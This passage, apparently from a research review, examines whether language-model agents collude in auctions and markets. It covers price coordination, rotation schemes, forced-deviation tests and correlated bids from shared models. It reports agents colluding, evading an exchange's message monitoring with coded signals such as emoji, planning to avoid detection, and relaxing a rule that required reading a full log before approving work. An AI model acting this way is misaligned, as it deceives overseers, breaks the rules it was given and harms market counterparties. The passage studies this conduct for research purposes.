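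Without any instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce and so is weak evidence that the private channel changed the agents' actions. The rating of the pair's messages rose by a point or more for only two models. When the researchers told the pair to pursue its joint gain, each measure rose for 15 of the 19 models. Across models, the two measures were only weakly correlated (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it), and with 19 models neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

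Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" to describe agents that plan collusion in their messages but then often act normally. Some of these agents may have changed their minds, while others may have been unable to carry out the plan. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments. A bidder can always raise or lower its own bid, so inability is a less likely explanation for a broken promise in an auction. The study's tasks were cooperative, however, so we can't infer from the results how often bidders would keep an agreement.

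Agents can also begin to collude without stating an agreement, even when they can message each other. In the main experiment of *Sticky Collusion*, two agents checked each other's work under a rule that they could approve it only after reading a complete log, which was too long to send. The reward usually favoured approving it anyway. Of the 45 pairs that came to do so, only nine began with an explicit agreement in the chat. In the other 36, at least one agent relaxed the rule on its own.

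Collusion seemed more likely to continue after the chat was deleted if the agents had made an explicit agreement. When the researcher deleted the old chat from the memories of pairs running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the five pairs with an explicit agreement still colluded in 96% of the following episodes, compared with 22% for the ten pairs without one. The agents with an agreement may have restated it elsewhere, such as in the written reasons for their decisions. If bidding agents behave similarly, a firm that deletes only the messages between its agents might not end an agreement.

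### Messages in a metals market

Agrawal and colleagues provide the most direct test of how messages affect prices. In their double auction, five sellers and five buyers trade metal. Each lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent can trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The researchers began every session with random bids between $80 and $85 and asking prices between $95 and $100. They take $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price.

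The researchers ran ten sessions in which GPT-4.1 sellers could message each other and ten in which they could not. They also tested how the sellers responded to two kinds of pressure. For the first, which they call urgency, sellers received a note from the company's chief executive saying that management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades and that a seller without healthy margins would be decommissioned. For the second, oversight, the researchers warned sellers in the prompt that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke their licences for collusion. Another language model rated the messages, and once it gave the highest rating, the sellers could send at most five characters at a time.

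The table shows average results. The last column is an estimate made by dividing the sellers' total profit by the difference between the average price and the $80 cost.

| GPT-4.1 sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
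| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

When sellers could exchange messages, their asking prices stayed above $90 and became more alike over time. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the written reasoning of sellers that could communicate as showing more signs of coordination, even though it was not given their messages. Its ratings were consistent when the researchers repeated them, but this does not establish that they were accurate.

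The effect on what buyers paid is less certain. The average trade price was $2.81 higher with messages, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap ($88.06 to $92.87 with messages and $86.18 to $89.69 without). The average with messages, $90.52, was also almost exactly the price the researchers consider competitive.

The $90 benchmark has the same weakness as the one in the energy auction. With as many sellers as buyers and one lot each, any common price from $80 to $100 is an equilibrium of a single round, so a price of $96, though bad for buyers, does not by itself show that sellers are holding back from competing. The messages are stronger evidence of coordination than the prices. In one session, a seller wrote that "seller unity" was the group's strongest tool and urged the others to stay above $96.57.

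The sellers under urgency asked for much higher prices, but the note gave each of them a reason to do so independently. It rewarded a high average price on completed trades, which a seller can achieve by refusing every low offer. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this reluctance to sell might raise prices without collusion.

Oversight lowered the average price from $90.52 to $86.24, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Oversight combined a warning with a limit on messages, so the experiment can't show which did more. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate within the limit by sending "wait", a downward arrow or an emoji. Others tried to avoid detection, and one planned to seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Oversight made almost no difference when the sellers also faced urgency. A firm that threatens its agent over margins could therefore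 cancel out a warning from the exchange.

The choice of model had a less clear effect. With buyers of both models, GPT-4.1 sellers traded at an average of $91.44 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63, though the confidence intervals overlap here too. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asking prices to complete a trade. Groups with three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers traded at $89.37 and made the highest average profit, $638, so mixing models did not prevent sellers from making high profits.

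### Why more coordination often earned less

Sellers earn their margin only when they trade. Without messages, they made about $7.71 on each of roughly 79 lots, for a total of $613. With messages and urgency, they made $16.26 per lot but sold only about 23, for a total of $378. If every possible trade had taken place at $90, they would have made $1,500.

Sellers that held out for high prices faced buyers that could also hold out. In one session under urgency, a seller noted in round 10 that nobody had traded and that buyers' bids had not risen, then decided to keep its asking price at $96.77. Each missed trade wastes $20 of value, so a standoff hurts both sides. The market could have created $3,000 of value over 30 rounds, but with messages it created about $860.

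The link between coordination and low profit is not firmly established. The confidence interval for sellers' profit without messages runs from $385 to $919, which includes the $451 they made with messages. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude sellers, yet made more profit on average ($603 compared with $536). It is safer to conclude that agreeing to ask for a high price does not guarantee a high profit if buyers can refuse to pay it.

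Stubborn bargaining can also cause agents to miss trades, even without any agreement between them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reports a double auction in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers could not exchange messages. The agents had different values and costs, so supply and demand met at a competitive price of $2.00, with six trades per round. In the fifth and final round, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents completed an average of 4.1 trades at an average price of $2.24, while GPT-5.4 agents completed 3.5 at $1.82. The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by only one cent at a time and ran out of opportunities to trade.

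One model's prices were above the competitive price and the other's were below it, although neither model had a channel for making agreements. Struski and colleagues conclude that high prices among language-model traders are harder to attribute to collusion than economists would normally assume. This also applies to the metals market, where comparing sessions with and without messages is more informative than comparing either kind with $90, because the same bargaining habits should be present in both.

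### A small test with a newer model

GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and this experiment has had little follow-up with later models. The closest is the GPT-6-Luna pilot in *Sticky Collusion*, which used the same metals market with seller chat and pressure from the chief executive. After 20 rounds, one of the five sessions was trading at $97.13. The other four were trading between $86.68 and $90.50, well below the $96.26 that GPT-4.1 sellers averaged under urgency.

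Five sessions are too few to conclude that newer models collude less, especially as prices in this market can settle almost anywhere. All five sellers asked the same price every hour in every session, including those with ordinary prices. They might have used the chat to agree on a price, but as copies of one model, they could also have matched the last trade independently. Every session started with the chat switched on, so the pilot cannot distinguish these explanations. Nobody appears to have run a 2026 repeat of the game in which sellers proposed taking turns, although a repeat that recorded the winners and prices would be simple to run.

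### What carries over to procurement

Agents would probably be as willing to propose a scheme in procurement as in double auctions, because a supplier can write that it will offer 70 if its rival offers 71 without any unusual auction rules. The attempts to avoid oversight could also recur wherever suppliers' agents can exchange messages, although nobody has measured how often this happens in procurement.

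The private deals between buyers and sellers would not work the same way in a procurement auction where the winner receives its own offer. In a double auction, a seller can ask 14, have the buyer bid 50, and receive the midpoint, 32. In the procurement auction, a supplier that offers 14 gets 14.

The lost profits also depend on the double auction. If three suppliers agree on $96 and the buyer has committed to accept the lowest offer up to $100, one of them gets the job and the full $16 margin. If the buyer instead cancels the auction or sets a reserve price below $96, the suppliers lose the sale, much as the sellers in the metals market did.

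Procurement also gives suppliers a stronger reason to take turns. In the metals market, all five sellers can find a buyer at $96 in the same round, so none has to give up a sale. When there is only one job, suppliers who agree on a price must still decide who gets it, and they can do so by rotation.

Suppliers who take turns winning a procurement auction have more reason to break their agreement than the metal sellers do. A metal seller that already has a buyer gains nothing by undercutting the others' price of $96. If three suppliers take turns winning a monthly job that costs $80 and pays $96, each averages $5.33 a month in profit, but one whose turn it is to lose can bid $95.99 and make $15.99 at once. The steady prices in the metals market therefore don't show that language models would keep a promise to lose a procurement auction.

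## What keeps a bidder from breaking the pattern

Whether bidders tie at a low price or take turns winning, one of them can usually gain immediately by competing a little harder. It has a reason to hold back only if competing harder would lose it more in later auctions than it gains now.

### Does collusion require punishment?

Most economists call an outcome collusive only if the other firms would respond to a breach by making it unprofitable. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a price above the competitive level and punish it for departing from that price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes the standard view as explicitly requiring threats, a requirement that separates collusion from high prices caused by a "failure to optimize".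 By this standard, nobody knows whether the GPT-4 bidders that paid an average of 77 cents for a $1 item colluded.

One objection is that the seller lost 23 cents a round either way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Abada and colleagues, who argue that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy or learning method produced them. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) gives this objection some support with a model of two firms that use pricing algorithms. The model rules out every channel for explicit or implicit collusion, but prices still repeatedly end up above the competitive level.

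How stable the seller's loss is depends on why bids stay low. Suppose bids stay at 77 cents because neither agent has worked out that 78 would earn more. If one firm then installs a better model, it will start bidding 78, and its rival will have to raise its bid or lose every round. But if bids stay at 77 because each agent would answer a higher bid with a long series of bids near $1, the better model will find that outbidding loses money, and the seller's loss will continue.

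A seller can work out how much it has lost without knowing why, but to recover the money it has to know the cause, because the remedy may depend on the cause.

A response to a breach is not always a punishment, however. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, points out that firms in most competitive markets also cut their prices when a rival does, to protect their own sales. Stronger evidence of collusion would be a firm that gives up some of its own profit to make a rival's breach unprofitable, or that passes up an obvious short-term gain.

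### How patient the bidders must be

Suppose two bidders both value the item at v and have kept the price close to zero. If either breaks the pattern, both bid competitively from then on and earn nothing. Whether breaking the pattern is profitable depends on the discount factor δ.

If the bidders tie every round and a coin toss picks the winner, each expects v/2 per round. By the calculation given earlier for N bidders, they can sustain this if δ is at least 1/2.

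Strict rotation requires more patience. The bidder whose turn it is to lose gets nothing now, v in the next round, nothing in the round after, and so on. The value of waiting is:

δv + δ³v + δ⁵v + … = δv / (1 − δ²)

By outbidding the designated winner, it would get almost v at once and nothing afterwards. Waiting is at least as good if δ / (1 − δ²) ≥ 1, which gives:

δ ≥ (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.62

Banchio and Skrzypacz explain the difference between the two schemes by noting that breaking a tie raises a bidder's chance of winning from one half to one, while breaking a rotation raises it from zero to one.

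In a three-bidder rotation, the latest winner has the most to gain from breaking the pattern, because it must sit out two rounds before its next turn. It will wait only if δ² + δ³ ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.75. The bidder next in line needs only about 0.68. The rotation is therefore most likely to break down when the latest winner tries to win again.

| Lowest discount factor that sustains the pattern | Ties at a low price | Strict rotation |
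|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 bidders | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 bidders | 0.90 | 0.93 |

These thresholds don't depend on how low the price is. At a price of 77 cents, a breach gains at most 23 cents, but each later turn is also worth only 23 cents. Coarse bidding steps change the thresholds slightly. With the 19 possible bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auction, the two-bidder thresholds are 0.49 for ties and 0.63 for rotation.

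The thresholds also assume that bidders compete forever after a breach. If two bidders who tie at a low price compete for only two rounds after a breach and then go back to tying, they need a discount factor of at least 0.62 rather than 0.50. A single round of competition is enough only if they value the future as much as the present.

Interest rates alone would rarely make firms too impatient to collude, since at 10% a year the discount factor between monthly auctions is above 0.99. The risk that the auctions will end matters more. If the buyer has a 40% chance of stopping after each auction, the discount factor is at most 0.6, so two suppliers could sustain tied bids but not a rotation.

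These thresholds are harder to apply to language models, which have no discount factor unless someone gives them one. Fish and colleagues tried to give GPT-4 agents one in their posted-price experiment by telling them that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory this should weaken restraint, but the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without the instruction. The agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

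A larger difference in patience can matter. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, which also studies posted prices, pairs of patient agents kept prices high and short-sighted pairs did not. Patient pairs raised prices by 22% with DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% with a newer closed-source model.

### Rotation without punishment in second-price auctions

Two bidders can rotate in a second-price auction without any threat of retaliation. The designated winner bids the item's full value of $1, and the other bidder sets the price by bidding close to zero. The other bidder could win only by bidding $1 or more, and it would then pay $1, so it would gain nothing by breaking the pattern.

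In Banchio and Skrzypacz's version, the highest possible bid is 95 cents, so the designated loser could tie at that bid, win half the time and make 2.5 cents on average. Even so, the rotation needs a discount factor of only 1/37, or about 0.03.

Unlike restraint in a first-price auction, this rotation could also survive a known final round, because even then the designated loser has nothing to gain by breaking it.

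A definition of collusion that requires punishment would exclude this example, even though the seller receives almost nothing and the bidders take turns as a cartel might. No bidder would lose future profit by breaking the pattern, so a researcher who looked only for retaliation would miss it.

This rotation is weak because the designated loser also has no reason to keep its bid low. If it bids 90 cents by mistake, it still loses and pays nothing, but the winner's profit falls from nearly $1 to 10 cents. Bidders may also struggle to reach a pattern that is easy to sustain. The Q-learning programs in second-price auctions ended up competing at 95 cents, even though rotation is in theory easier there than in a first-price auction.

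### A habit that makes a breach unprofitable

In a first-price auction, agents can discourage each other from breaking the pattern without intending to. The two agents described earlier raise their bids by 1 after losing and lower them by 1 after winning. The item is worth 10 to each, and they alternate wins at a price of 6.

Suppose agent A is due to lose with a bid of 5 against B's 6, and a researcher makes A bid 7 instead. A wins and earns a profit of 3. In the next round, A lowers its bid to 6 and B raises its bid to 7, so B wins. The agents then keep taking turns winning, but at a price of 7.

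| Round | A's profit without the breach | A's profit with the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

If A breaks the pattern, it wins one round earlier but makes 3 per win instead of 4. Breaking the pattern is worth 3 / (1 − δ²) in total, where δ is the discount factor, and waiting is worth 4δ / (1 − δ²). A therefore gains by breaking the pattern only if 3 is greater than 4δ, which means δ is below 3/4. A more patient bidder earns more by keeping to the pattern.

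B raised its bid because it had lost, as it would have after any loss. Neither agent was trying to punish the other, but a simple habit like B's can still enforce a pattern without anyone intending it.

The same habit also gives a very patient bidder a reason to break the pattern by bidding low. Suppose A is due to win at 6 against 5 but deliberately bids 4. B wins at 5 and lowers its next bid to 4, while A raises its bid to 5 and wins. From then on they alternate at 5. A has given up a profit of 4 for a profit of 5 one round later, which is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.80. The price of 6 is safe from both one-round breaches only if the discount factor is between 0.75 and 0.80. The second breach also leaves the seller worse off, so breaking the pattern does not always restore competition.

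### Copying a market to test for punishment

Agents may never break the pattern on their own, but forcing one to do so shows how its rival would respond. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) applied this forced-deviation test to language models that set prices or traded a financial asset, but did not test auctions.

The researchers copied a running market, including each agent's notes and record of past rounds. In the copy, they replaced one agent's action for a single round, then continued both versions with the same random draws. For example, if both sellers charge $1.81, the researchers might lower one seller's price to $1.63 in the copy. If the other seller then charges $1.63 in the copy but stays at $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut.

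In this pricing game, a seller that cares only about its current profit would also follow a rival's price cut, by roughly 30% to 45% of the cut, so following a cut is not always punishment. Tran and Yu therefore looked for larger responses. They called such a response enforcement if the breach was also unprofitable, regardless of the rule that produced the response.

They used several controls:

- Some agents had instructions to punish. Qwen3-8B agents told to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut lowered their prices by 1.72 times the rival's cut, so the test could detect punishment.
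- Other agents had instructions to care only about the current round, which removes the motive to punish.
- The researchers also multiplied all money amounts by ten. This should not affect how competitive the prices are, but it did for six of the seven setups they tested with their own prompt. Those agents seemed to be anchoring on familiar numbers instead of responding to the market.

Of the nine prompted models that set prices without being told to punish, only GPT-5.2 punished. The table shows how much of a 10% price cut the rival matched in the next round.

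| Pricing agent | Share of the cut followed | Share a current-profit maximiser would follow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, long-run profit | 101% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2, current round only | 45% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b, long-run profit | 42% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20b, long-run profit | 23% | 41% |

Even GPT-5.2 rarely sustained high prices. Only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. In one of these two sessions, one seller's notes contained a plan to keep the price stable at $1.81 and match any cut in full. The researchers restarted that session with the same notes and history but told the agents to care only about the current round. That seller then lowered its price by only 40% of the other seller's cut on average, although its notes still contained the plan.

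This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 matched cuts because of their effect on future profit. The evidence that a cut would lose money is weaker. Cuts also lost money against the short-sighted version, partly because the seller that cut its price also changed its later prices.

When the trading models were not told to punish a breach, none of them did. Some could exchange messages. Qwen3-8B traders often proposed acting together, but they never threatened to retaliate and did not respond when the researchers forced a breach.

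Tran and Yu also trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by trial and error against scripted rivals. One version faced a rival that always copied its last price, so it learned to keep its price high. Another faced a rival that often undercut it, and it learned to match the cuts. When paired with a copy of itself, each version charged about twice its cost and made about 1.5 times the competitive profit. A 10% price cut was profitable in the pair trained against the copying rival, because the other seller didn't respond, but it lost money in the pair trained against the undercutting rival, because the other seller matched it.

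The sales records of the two pairs would look nearly identical, even though only one pair made undercutting unprofitable. That enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs with the undercutting rival, and undercutting by up to 5% was still profitable.

### How the test would work in a first-price auction

No published study appears to have run a forced-deviation test on language models bidding in an auction. In such a test, if two agents had been tying at 77 cents for the $1 item, researchers could copy the auction, make one agent bid 78 cents for a single round, and compare its rival's later bids with the rival's bids in the unchanged version.

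Bids would need a different benchmark from the one Tran and Yu used for prices. If two bidders have each been bidding 77 cents and one breaks the pattern by bidding 78, the other would bid 79 if it expects 78 again and cares only about the next round. It would be raising its bid by two cents in response to a one-cent breach, so even fully matching the breach would be weaker than the ordinary competitive response.

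A bid of 95 cents would be better evidence of punishment. If it won against a rival's bid of 78, the agent would make 5 cents, when it could have made 21 by bidding 79. The agent might still have misjudged its rival, so researchers should run the same test on agents told to care only about the current round. If those agents also jumped to 95 cents, the response would look more like an error than an attempt to deter a breach.

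The test would also have to last long enough for later losses to offset the gain from a breach. Each agent makes an average of 11.5 cents a round from ties at 77, and a breach at 78 earns 22 cents at once, a gain of 10.5. If the rival matches 78 and they tie there from then on, each loses only half a cent per round, so it takes 21 later rounds to cancel the gain. Tran and Yu followed their markets for four to eight rounds after a breach, which would be too short to detect that effect. A short test would be enough if the rival bid 95 cents for five rounds before returning to 77, because that would cost the other agent about 57 cents.

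To test a suspected rotation, researchers would make the designated loser outbid the winner. They should then compare profits over complete cycles, since the timing of each agent's turns affects the result. For the agents that alternate at 6, for example, breaking the pattern looks profitable after one or three rounds but unprofitable after two or four. With three bidders, researchers should also test the latest winner separately from the bidder next in line, because the latest winner has more to gain.

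Experiments that force a rival's bid down as well as up would help show whether an agent is punishing competition or reacting to any change. Tran and Yu found that Q-learning programs lowered their prices whether a rival had raised or cut its price, so they were responding to any departure from the usual pattern. Similarly, an agent that raised its bid sharply after a rival bid too little would not be specifically punishing competition.

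Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) ran the closest test in an auction, in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*. They simulated four power generators that repeatedly offered electricity to a grid operator, which accepted the cheapest combination of offers the network could carry. Reinforcement-learning programs, not language models, set the generators' offers. Each program saw prices across the network but not its rivals' offers.

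Once the programs had settled, the researchers made one generator submit whatever offer would earn it the most if the others repeated their latest offers. Unlike Tran and Yu, they continued the breach for many rounds, which could also reveal a strategy that punishes only persistent breaches. They counted the response as punishment if the other generators lowered their offers, reducing the deviator's profit, and then gradually returned to their earlier ones. They also checked whether high prices survived when the programs had little memory and gave little weight to the future.

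In forced-deviation tests, some high-profit outcomes supported a finding of tacit collusion, but others did not necessarily support one. This shows that such a test can work in a procurement auction, but it provides little evidence about language models.

Researchers can run these tests only on agents they can copy and control, but a seller usually has no access to its bidders' models, notes or instructions. Tran and Yu suggest testing such agents in a replica of the market, or comparing breaches across similar markets, though the results would be less precise.

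### Does written worry about price wars keep bids low?

An agent may hold back because it expects retaliation, even if its rival would not retaliate. Fish and colleagues looked for such an expectation in the plans their GPT-4 pricing agents wrote. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

To test whether such worries affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in their runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also erased its separate file of insights, in case it contradicted the new plan. Across 3,024 tests, the next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount.

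The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so the opposite results show that the content of the notes matters. But the effect is small, and the tests covered only rounds 2 to 13 of 300-round runs. The tests show that a worry written in the notes can influence the next price, but they don't establish that it keeps prices high for hundreds of rounds.

Fish and colleagues found that, under the instructions that led to higher prices, a seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. They consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu found a stronger relationship among gpt-oss-20b agents told to care only about the current round. Those agents had no reason to punish, so the pattern is weak evidence of punishment.

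Agents that write about retaliation may not carry it out. In Tran and Yu's tests, open-weight pricing agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none punished a price cut unless instructed to. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did match cuts.

For auctions, the same experiment would replace a bidder's plans with a warning that a higher bid could start a bidding war. If its next bid fell, this would show that worry about a bidding war can suppress bids. Researchers would still need to force a bidder to break the pattern to see whether its rival responds. Fish and colleagues ran neither test in their auctions.

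## Similar bids from a shared model

A seller can also lose money when bidders neither lower their bids overall nor take turns winning. If two rival firms use the same language model, their agents' bids may rise and fall together. When one agent bids low, the seller then has no higher bid from the other to accept.

### Why the seller does better when bids differ

Suppose each of two agents makes bids that are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1. The seller collects the higher bid, which equals the average of the two bids plus half the gap between them:

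max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

The two bids average 50 cents in the long run, however they are related, but the gap between them depends on whether they move together.

| How the two bids move | Average gap | Average highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| Together (both bid x) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Independently | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Oppositely (one bids x, the other 1 − x) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Matching bids cost the seller 17 cents a round, a quarter of what it would earn from independent bids. The loss grows with the number of bidders. With ten bidders, the highest independent bid would average 91 cents, while matching bids would still bring in an average of 50 cents.

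Each agent's own record looks the same in all three cases. The agent bids 50 cents on average, spreads its bids evenly between $0 and $1, and wins half the rounds. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) points out that checks on one bidder at a time can miss this kind of loss. An auditor has to compare the agents' bids round by round.

Matching errors can help the bidders by more than they hurt the seller. Suppose one bidder values the item at 80 cents and the other at 60. Each aims to bid half its value, but its model adds or subtracts 15 cents at random. If the errors are independent, the bids are equally likely to be 55 and 45, 55 and 15, 25 and 45, or 25 and 15. The price averages 45 cents, and the bidder with the lower value wins a quarter of the time. If both models make the same error, the bids are either 55 and 45 or 25 and 15. The average price falls to 40 cents,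 and the bidder with the higher value always wins. On average, the seller loses 5 cents, while the bidders' joint profit rises from 30 to 40 cents.

Outside competition can reverse the bidders' gain from matching bids. Xu and colleagues give the example of two bidders who value an item at $1 and face an outsider who always bids 90 cents. If the two spread their bids evenly between $0 and $1, at least one of them beats the outsider 19% of the time with independent bids but only 10% of the time with matching bids. Matching bids also lower their joint profit from 0.9 to 0.5 cents a round.

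### Why rotation still hurts the seller

The result that bids moving in opposite directions raise revenue holds only if each bidder's overall spread of bids stays the same. A bid rotation changes that spread, so the result does not apply, and the seller loses even though one agent bids high when the other bids low.

The table compares agents that each bid 80 cents half the time and 40 cents the other half with agents that rotate at the low bids from Banchio and Skrzypacz's example.

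| Two bidders | Each agent's average bid | Seller's average price |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or 40 cents, always matching | 60 cents | 60 cents |
| 80 or 40 cents, independent | 60 cents | 70 cents |
| 80 or 40 cents, always opposite | 60 cents | 80 cents |
| Rotation, 10 cents against 5 | 7.5 cents | 10 cents |

In the rotation, the designated loser bids only 5 cents, so the winner can win with 10. The seller loses because both agents' bids have fallen, even though they still move in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues' description of taking turns as unprofitable for bidders is true only if the bidders keep their overall spread of bids fixed.

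### Whether matching bids can last

When agents submit matching low bids, any one of them can win for certain by bidding a cent more. Whether matching costs the seller money in the long run depends on whether the agents notice this.

*Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) compares two standards for first-price auctions in which bidders know each other's values. Under the stricter standard, no bidder can gain by changing any of its bids, even after learning which bid it is about to make. The seller then receives at least the second-highest value, which is the full $1 for the $1 item, however closely the bids are correlated. The weaker standard requires only that no bidder would have earned more by making one fixed bid in every round. Revenue can then fall to 26% of the second-highest value.

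Matching bids can produce this 26-cent price for the $1 item. Suppose both agents always make the same bid, which varies between 0 and 63 cents, and the probability that it is no more than b dollars is:

0.37 / (1 − b)

The price averages 26 cents, so each agent makes an average of 37 cents a round. An agent that switched to bidding 50 cents every time would win 74% of the rounds and make 50 cents in each, again averaging 37 cents a round. No other fixed bid would earn more. But an agent that noticed the bids matched could add a cent to each of its usual bids, win every round and make about 73 cents a round.

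Zhang (2026), in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, finds a similar worst case for common-value auctions under the weaker standard. The seller's revenue can be at its lowest when all bidders submit the same bid, but that minimum is above zero and rises with the number of bidders.

These results suggest that matching is most likely to last among agents that do not react closely to each other. If two copies of a capable model noticed the opportunity at the same time, they might keep matching, but at rising prices.

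### How alike copies of a model bid

Xu and colleagues tested 20 models from 19 developers. They paired each model with three different prompts to make 60 agents, which bid in a first-price auction for the same sequence of made-up orders. The agents bid for 200 rounds at each of five temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

Any two sensible agents will bid more for a more valuable order, so correlation between their bids does not alone show that a shared model influenced them. The researchers therefore predicted each agent's bids from six features of the order, including its size and urgency, and measured the correlation between the prediction errors for different agents. The table shows the results of their strictest check, which allowed for combinations of features and tested each prediction on rounds not used to produce it.

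| Temperature | Two copies of one model | 95% confidence interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

The interval for copies of one model excludes zero only at a temperature of 0.3. With a simpler prediction from two features, the correlation at that temperature was +0.110, so about half of the apparent similarity came from agents reacting alike to other features of the orders. Correlations also varied by developer, from +0.17 to −0.05. The decline in correlation at higher temperatures is fairly well established, since chance would produce a trend this consistent only about 2 times in 1,000.

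Many firms would run their agents at a temperature where this experiment found no correlation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the default temperature for models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek was 1.0, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 models accept no other value.

Most of the 20 models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, so the figures may not hold for current models. The copies also had different prompts. Two firms that bought the same ready-made bidding agent would share its prompt as well as its model, so their bids could be more alike than those in the experiment.

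### How much a small correlation costs

A correlation of 0.053 is too small to cost a seller much. Suppose two agents bid the same amount on average, and their bids follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The highest bid then averages:

average bid + σ × √((1 − ρ)/π)

Raising the correlation from zero to 0.053 lowers this by about 0.015σ. If σ is 29 cents, as it is for bids spread evenly between $0 and $1, the seller loses about 0.4 cents a round. With ten copies of the same model, the loss would be about 1.2 cents. By comparison, the seller lost 23 cents a round on a $1 item when GPT-4 agents received the low-bid text.

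This is only a rough guide, because σ should cover only the part of the bids that order features cannot explain. Xu and colleagues give no estimate of lost revenue for their language-model agents. They found that the estimate changed about tenfold depending on how they separated the predictable part of a bid from the rest. They present the experiment as evidence that the effect exists, not as a measure of its size.

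Such a small correlation would also be hard to detect in a single pair of bidders. Over 200 rounds, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative, and a correlation of 0.053 would be distinguishable from chance only after about 1,400 rounds. The researchers could detect it because they averaged over 60 pairs of copies.

In a real market, other sources of correlation could completely hide the similarity that comes from a shared model. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, in which 39 specialist bidders competed to add the next block of transactions. After they adjusted for public information, the most similar 5% of bidder pairs had correlations above about 0.9. Some of these pairs were one operator lawfully bidding under two names. When the researchers excluded pairs that shared an operator or submitted bids at the same times,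 the top 5% still had correlations above 0.50.

### Shared information can look like a shared model

Copies of a model may bid alike simply because their firms give them the same information. In *Beyond Independent Values*, Sheng and Guo (2026) had GPT-4o mini agents bid in one-off auctions for advertising slots in a chatbot's answers. Each agent read the user's conversation, a profile of its brand and a description of current demand, which was the same for every brand and ranged from very weak to very strong.

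Within a conversation, the bids of two brands had a correlation of +0.66. When Sheng and Guo subtracted the average bid for each combination of conversation and demand level, the correlation fell to −0.01. The agents bid alike because they reacted to the same news about demand, and agents running different models might have done the same.

The prompt affected how strongly the agents reacted. Agents that received only qualitative facts had a correlation of +0.78 within a conversation, while agents told to reason step by step from figures on how often advertisements lead to sales had a correlation of +0.06. The less correlated agents were nevertheless worse for the seller, because their median bid was 5 cents, compared with 30 cents for the others.

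Sellers can profit from correlated bids if the correlation reflects what the bidders are willing to pay. Sheng and Guo designed an auction that treats a high bid from one brand as evidence that a second brand also values the slot highly, and raises the second brand's price. It earned 6.2% more than a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve price. The method would be less useful if the bids matched only because copies of a model made the same errors.

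### When similar models compete harder

Similarity can also raise bids, because a bidder with a close rival has less room to bid below its value. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) simulated auctions for the right to answer users' prompts. Each bidder was an AI model whose value for a prompt depended on how likely it was to answer correctly and what the answer would cost. The study took these values from test results for 110 models and calculated approximate equilibrium bids from them, so the language models did not choose the bids.

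The winner bid 12.3% below its value on average when the bidders were four similar chat models, and 19.8% below when they were four models with about the same average ability but different strengths. The winner bid closer to its value in the similar group because the second-best model was usually closer behind the best one. When one strong model faced three weaker specialists, the winner bid 29.1% below its value.

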